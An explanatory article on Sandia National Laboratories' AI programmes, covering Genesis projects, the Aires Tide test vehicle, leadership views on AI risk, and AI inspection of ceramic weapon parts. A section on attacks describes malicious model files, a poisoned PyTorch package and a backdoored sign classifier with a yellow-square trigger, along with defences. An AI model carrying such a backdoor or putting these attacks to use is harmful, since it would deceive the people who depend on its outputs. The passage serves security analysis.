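| Sandia's project leader | What the team plans to develop |
|---|---|
| Tommie Catanach | An AI system, Agent Bayes, that helps scientists design experiments and test theories against evidence |
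| Mary Alice Cusentino | Digital twins, or detailed computer models, of materials that must survive inside fusion machines |
| Guangping Xu | Maps of critical minerals that update while a crew is drilling |
| Jackie Chen | A reusable model of complex flows, such as wind, combustion and aerosols |
| Lekha Patel | Better representation of how airborne particles affect clouds and rain |
| Umakant Mishra | Predictions of underground biological, chemical and water processes that affect geothermal energy |

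Sandia is also a partner in 17 projects that other institutions lead. Sixteen are in Phase I, in which teams test whether a way of using AI helps research. Their subjects include materials, synthetic biology, quantum science, advanced nuclear technology and the electricity grid. The seventeenth project, a larger one in Phase II, uses AI to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear power plants.

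The programme had about $293 million available for research, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. That would average about $1 million for each of the 278 projects, but Phase II projects are larger, so a typical Phase I award is probably smaller. Sandia did not publish the amounts for its projects. National laboratories lead 87 of the 278, or about five for each of the DOE's 17 laboratories, so Sandia's six are close to the average. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports seven of its own in *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). By October the national total had risen to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

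Sandia's announcement described only plans, because the DOE had just selected the teams. Two of the six projects could help answer the question Gaudioso raised before Congress in 2024 about when scientists can rely on a model. Catanach's team will use Bayesian methods, which give each theory a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. Chen's model is supposed to estimate the uncertainty in its own predictions. The federated learning team is also adapting its workflow for Genesis, to train models of the equations that describe how quantities such as heat and pressure change over space and time.

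### Aires Tide

The NNSA's first demonstration under Genesis, Aires Tide, was closer to weapons work. It is a cone-shaped flight-test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. The NNSA led the project, and the three weapons laboratories worked on it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes weapon parts. The full-size version is 11 feet tall, and a 3D printer made its body from a heat-resistant nickel alloy in less than six days.

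Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part, told SIGNAL Media that the team had connected AI to its simulation software. When an engineer wanted, for example, a structure that would hold a payload in a certain place and keep it cool in flight, the AI ran simulations of different designs, compared the results and offered several options. Los Alamos and Livermore contributed large computers. Sandia assembled and tested smaller versions, used its wind tunnels and carried out a drop test in Utah on 19 May 2026. Kansas City's New Mexico branch printed the full-size metal body.

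According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years. The May drop came later. The work began before the Genesis Mission, which started in late November, so Genesis cannot have been responsible for all of it.

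NNSA (2026) put the gains higher, at "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing. Five months instead of two years is about five times faster, so the NNSA may have been comparing only part of the process. Both figures combine the effect of AI with that of 3D printing, which saved time by making seven nested pieces at once. Turner said the team has data for comparing cost and time. The team could measure the AI's contribution by giving the same requirements to engineers who have the same printer and simulation software but no AI.

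The flight tests were more limited than the NNSA's announcement suggested. The NNSA reported two successful drops of "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet, but SIGNAL Media reported that both used smaller versions and that the team recovered only one. Sandia described the version in its own drop test as half-scale. An object dropped from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, even without air resistance. A warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres a second, with roughly 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could test stability, sensors and some vibration, but not the heat of such a re-entry.

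Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A vehicle that failed 70% of the time would still survive two independent flights 9% of the time. Sandia called Aires Tide a concept demonstrator and "not for production", and two flights may be enough for that purpose. They showed that a vehicle designed this way could be built and flown, but the laboratory needs far more assurance for a weapon.

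A test vehicle is nevertheless a sensible place to try AI design. If it fails, the laboratories lose data and some hardware. Engineers can heat, shake and X-ray the finished part to find out whether it works, without having to understand the AI that designed it. Checking the AI would be much harder if it were inside a weapon and making decisions during the weapon's use.

AI-assisted design makes physical tests more important, because a search through many designs tends to favour those that the simulation gets wrong. If 1,000 designs would all reach 300 °C in flight, and the simulation's random errors are typically about 10 °C, the design that looks coolest will appear to reach only about 268 °C, although it is no cooler than the rest. This underestimate grows as the AI tries more designs, and running the same simulation again will not reveal an error built into it. Engineers need to measure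 the chosen design in an oven or in flight, and count only those measurements as evidence that it stays cool enough.

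## Laura McGill's direction from May 2025 and what Sandia's leaders say about AI risk

McGill raised AI at her first town hall and news conference, both on 14 May 2025, whereas Peery had left it out of his first priorities. According to Beherec, her plans for the laboratory included "further embracing" new research, such as AI.

### "We engineer the solutions"

McGill told reporters that Sandia was "really leaning into AI" and called this a "Manhattan Project moment", referring to the urgency of bringing AI into national security. She credited the phrase to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had made the comparison on a visit to New Mexico earlier that year. The original project was also urgent, but its scientists still used scarce plutonium for a full test in July 1945 because they did not trust the implosion design without one.

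She described two main uses of AI, according to Aerospace America: pointing researchers towards alloys and metals "that maybe haven't been invented yet", with properties the nuclear deterrent needs, and improving business operations. She acknowledged that AI has "risks and constraints", but in Buntz's account she called them "actually manageable" and added, "We engineer the solutions." She doesn't name a particular risk in either account, or give evidence that Sandia has one under control.

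Her claim is plausible for the uses she named. If AI suggests a bad alloy, metallurgists can make a sample and test it, losing some time and metal. A buyer who checks an AI-drafted contract can correct it before anyone signs. The claim is harder to support for a mistake that stays hidden until a weapon has to work, or has to stay inert.

McGill discussed energy in more detail than any other AI problem that day. In an interview for the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs director* (2025), she said the nation needed to embrace AI and proposed reducing AI's demand for power through better algorithms, better computing infrastructure and neuromorphic processing, which imitates the brain but, she acknowledged, was not yet directly applicable to AI. She also wanted her tenure to be remembered for how quickly Sandia responded to the nation's needs, and she thought the lab had lost some of that speed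 after the Cold War.

By early 2026 McGill was talking more about savings. She told the Economic Forum of Albuquerque that AI was helping with procurement, contracts and facilities maintenance while overhead costs rose, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Quantum will be ‘scalable to real problems’ within a decade*. Sandia had shed about 400 jobs the year before, about 300 of them through voluntary departures, and she expected a further slight decline through attrition. She did not see AI threatening jobs in the near term but said it would change the mix of skills "a little bit" over time.

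In May 2026, at the end of her first year, McGill described Sandia as a large, complex system and listed AI applications among the things important to its future, along with quantum computing and sensing (Sandia Lab News' *Looking ahead and reflecting on the past*). She is not known to have testified to Congress on AI, and her May 2025 remark is still her fullest known statement on AI's risks.

### From an AI board to a chief AI officer

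The AI Board of Directors is partly responsible for turning this enthusiasm into rules, and it organises its strategy under the themes of awareness, readiness and advantage. Sandia reported that the board had set up a website with guidance, events and training, and had met with the DOE and the Department of Defense. Sandia has described the board's governance only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence a project must produce before staff rely on its AI.

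In August 2025 Sandia asked its workforce a single question about using AI at work, and 79% of the 8,573 people who replied saw at least some benefit, according to Sandia Lab News. That is about 6,800 people, or roughly two in five employees, since about half the workforce did not reply.

Dan Turner, who leads AI for nuclear deterrence, was less impressed by the poll than some of his colleagues. He wanted to know how many people could testify to "transformational impacts", and said many pilot projects make progress but struggle to grow once the pilot ends. Gregory Butler, who promotes AI in the facilities division, said his team tries to start from a problem and sometimes finds that other software or a changed process would solve it better than AI. Siva Rajamanickam wished the figure were 100%. He imagined a designer leaving AI agents to generate hypotheses, produce designs and evaluate them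 over a weekend.

Tina Nenoff, the AI strategy lead, said managers should give staff "top cover" for bringing AI into their work and cover the risks that might arise. This backing makes it easier for engineers to try a new tool. They need the same backing if they want to stop using one because its results look wrong, especially when the project has a deadline.

Speakers described that pressure at a summit on AI for nuclear deterrence on 17 and 18 March 2026, which drew more than 600 participants in person and online. Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence, said that timelines were shortening and that "not taking a risk is a risk". Nenoff said the prospect of two peer adversaries required Sandia to work differently, and called its results with AI astonishing. According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*, the laboratory had about nine AI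 projects for nuclear security, all with NNSA funding.

Jackson is right that delay is risky. If a replacement part arrives two years late, the armed forces must rely on an ageing one for two more years. But managers can see a late delivery and respond to it, whereas a hidden defect may go into every copy of a part and stay there for decades. Her slogan is a reason to compare the risk of delay with the risk of a hidden defect for each project, and the comparison will not always favour AI.

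In February 2026, Sandia Lab News described a project that includes two planned tools. One will flag sensitive information in the digital files that define weapon parts before Sandia releases them to outside suppliers. The normal classification review will still follow, so a person has a chance to catch whatever the tool misses. The second tool will "review and correct" mistakes such as formatting errors and missing parameters. Correcting is riskier than flagging, because an engineer is less likely to question a wrong value than an empty field.

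Rob Leland became chief AI officer in 2026 to see that Sandia implements AI, in the lab's words, "rapidly and responsibly". According to his laboratory biography, he had led the development of Sandia's cybersecurity strategy and, at the White House in 2014, a national plan for supercomputing. He left in 2017 for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and returned in 2021. His background suits both parts of the job, but speed and responsibility will sometimes conflict. He will do most for assurance if he can delay a project with weak evidence even when its managers and customers want to proceed.

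### Who answers for harm

Kevin Dixon, who led Sandia's Genesis work in January 2026, argued on a panel about research security that regulators should base rules on the outcomes of AI processes rather than try to write rules for each new tool. He saw "no difference between artificial intelligence and 'real intelligence'" in accountability. He argued that an organisation should be responsible for harm caused by an AI system it deployed, as it would be for an employee's bad judgement.

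The Council on Competitiveness' *The Intersection of Science and National Security* lists Dixon once as a programme director at Los Alamos and once as a programme director at Sandia. The Council's profile of him and the Albuquerque Journal both place him at Sandia, so the Los Alamos listing is probably a mistake.

His proposal has advantages. An organisation could not escape blame by pointing to its software, and the rule would not go out of date with each new model. It also puts responsibility on people who know how they are using the system and can decide not to use it.

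The comparison with human error is weaker because ten inspectors have different habits and blind spots, so one may notice what another overlooks, while ten copies of the same model all have the same flaws. Nicholas Generous of Los Alamos made a related point on the same panel when he warned that "AI can scale harm massively".

Holding an organisation accountable after harm also gives too little protection when the harm could exceed anything it can pay. Suppose a $1 million test would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. The test is worth $10 million to society, but an organisation that can lose at most $1 billion gains only $100,000 from it, and so has a financial reason to skip it. A nuclear detonation would be far worse, and no payment could undo it. Blame is also a weak deterrent when a defect may be found only after the people who approved the part have retired.

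Dixon's idea is more useful for weapons if "outcomes" includes test results from before deployment. A rule could require an inspection system to miss no more than a stated share of dangerous defects, whatever technology it uses, and require a named person to sign for the evidence. That would keep the flexibility he wants, and the signature would be similar to the one Sandia's director already puts on the annual stockpile letter. He may have intended something like this, but the Council's summary of his remarks covers only responsibility for harm and broad assessment of AI's effects.

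### Attacks on AI systems

A test for accidental errors may miss a flaw that an attacker introduced. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025), both of Sandia, argued that ordinary security assessments often overlook how AI changes an attacker's aims. An intruder may succeed just by making a detection system slower, less accurate or so prone to false alarms that people ignore it, without stealing files or taking over a network.

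Many of the openings for attackers come from the supply chain. Developers often download a pre-trained model instead of building their own, and models saved in one common file format can run hidden code when loaded. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and others turned up a year later. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. By default, the standard installer downloaded the attackers' version, which collected user names and files from the computers it was installed on.

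A model can also have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a model read ordinary stop signs correctly but classified those with a yellow square on them as speed limit signs. Testing with ordinary signs would not have revealed the problem.

They recommend digital signatures, audits of outside contributions, tools that look for backdoors, and trials in an isolated environment. A signature shows only that a file is the one its publisher released, so the publisher's own training data could still be compromised. They also advise limiting all automation in systems of AI agents, which is in tension with Rajamanickam's description of agents working through a weekend. The two are compatible if the agents can only run simulations and a person decides afterward what to do with the designs.

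On Dixon's panel, Rebecca Jackson, Sandia's chief privacy officer, said human error causes most of the breaches Sandia faces. She favoured more training and continuous assessment under federal risk frameworks. Sandia staff also discussed AI risks to national security in 2026, on an AI security panel held by a nonprofit in the Tri-Valley, the area around the Livermore site.

### Inspecting ceramic weapon parts

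The inspection of ceramic components is a concrete test of whether Sandia is managing the risks. These parts go into several weapon systems, and a crack, chip or void can ruin one. An inspector now spends up to an hour examining each part with a microscope and needs one to two years of training. In *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026), Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer in charge of the AI inspection project, says that manual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective because people get tired. Sandia aims to find more than 99% of defects in minutes.

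The new system takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior. Software divides each image into small patches, compares them with patterns it has learned and gives unusual areas a high anomaly score. Operators see the most suspicious results first, with the original image beside the AI's markings, and can confirm or overrule each result. If they cannot identify an anomaly, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review.

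In a finished component, missing a defect is more serious than raising a false alarm, because the part may go into a weapon. A false alarm wastes an operator's time or, at worst, a good part. A missed flaw is less serious in a billet, the block of ceramic from which Sandia makes the components, because inspectors can still find it when they examine the finished part.

In Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*, Adamczyk said operators would catch defects the AI misses. How many they catch depends on where they look and how visible the defects are. Suppose the AI finds 990 of 1,000 defects. If operators examine every image carefully and find 80% of the remaining ten, they miss two. If those ten are the faintest defects, which people also find hardest to see, operators might find only two and miss eight. If they look only at the areas the AI has marked,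 they miss all ten.

The ranking of images makes this harder. One clear crack is enough to reject a part, so showing the most likely crack first saves a lot of time on bad parts. But to pass a part, an operator has to be satisfied with all of it, including the images the AI ranked last. The operator will be least alert when viewing those images, and any defect the AI failed to recognise will be among them.

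Recall, the share of real defects that an inspection finds, can also hide a serious weakness. If five of 1,000 defects are of a rare kind and the AI finds all the others, its recall is 99.5%. That meets Sandia's target, even though the AI misses every defect of the rare kind.

Adamczyk called rare defects the harder problem. Discoloration or foreign material may appear in one part in 1,000 or fewer. To claim 99% recall for one kind of defect with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300 independent examples without a miss. Finding that many naturally occurring examples could require 300,000 parts, so the team makes some by marking parts or hitting them with a hammer. This is a sensible start, but a hammer crack may look different from a foreign particle that entered the ceramic before firing.

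Neither Sandia nor Buntz has published test results for the system, which Sandia planned to have running by early autumn 2026. The 99% figure is a goal, and the 80% figure is a rough estimate for industry, not a measurement of Sandia's own inspectors. To test the system convincingly, the team would mix parts with known defects into normal production without telling the operators, then report misses and false alarms for each kind of defect, for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They could check which parts were actually defective by cutting them open or using a different imaging method.

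Adamczyk said that Sandia was not yet giving the AI "full trust", but he expected a push to remove the human eventually, perhaps years from now, once defects were no longer getting through. Without an independent check, however, the record would look the same whether the AI was missing defects or there were none to find. Sandia would therefore have to keep planting known defects to test the AI after the operators had gone.

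### Sandia's case for its approach

A defender of Sandia could argue that if human inspectors miss one defect in five, refusing to use AI also leaves defects in the parts, and an imperfect system could still do better. Operators keep the final decision, and Sandia also tests weapon hardware in other ways and has independent teams assess the stockpile each year. None of the uses its leaders have described gives AI control over a weapon.

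Sandia has also worked on the evidence problem for years. *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a talk notice from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, described five years of research on Trusted AI, Sandia's label for making AI dependable enough for decisions with severe consequences. The research included work on a certification process. GovEvents' *Sandia National Laboratories* lists a workshop on formal methods for AI systems that Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory organised for September 2026. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification.

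This is a good defence of the ceramics project, provided that operators do examine what the AI has not marked. Engineers could also use formal methods to prove that the surrounding software never releases a part without an operator's approval, or that it never drops an image from the queue. A proof cannot establish that the AI will find every crack, because nobody can write a precise specification of them all.

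Sandia may also have test results that it cannot publish, because details of undetected flaws in weapon parts would help an adversary. The NNSA's field office, which approved SandiaAI Chat, could still provide outside scrutiny by examining the inspection results for each kind of defect. Sandia could then announce who reviewed the results and whether the system met its target, without revealing which flaws the system tends to miss.
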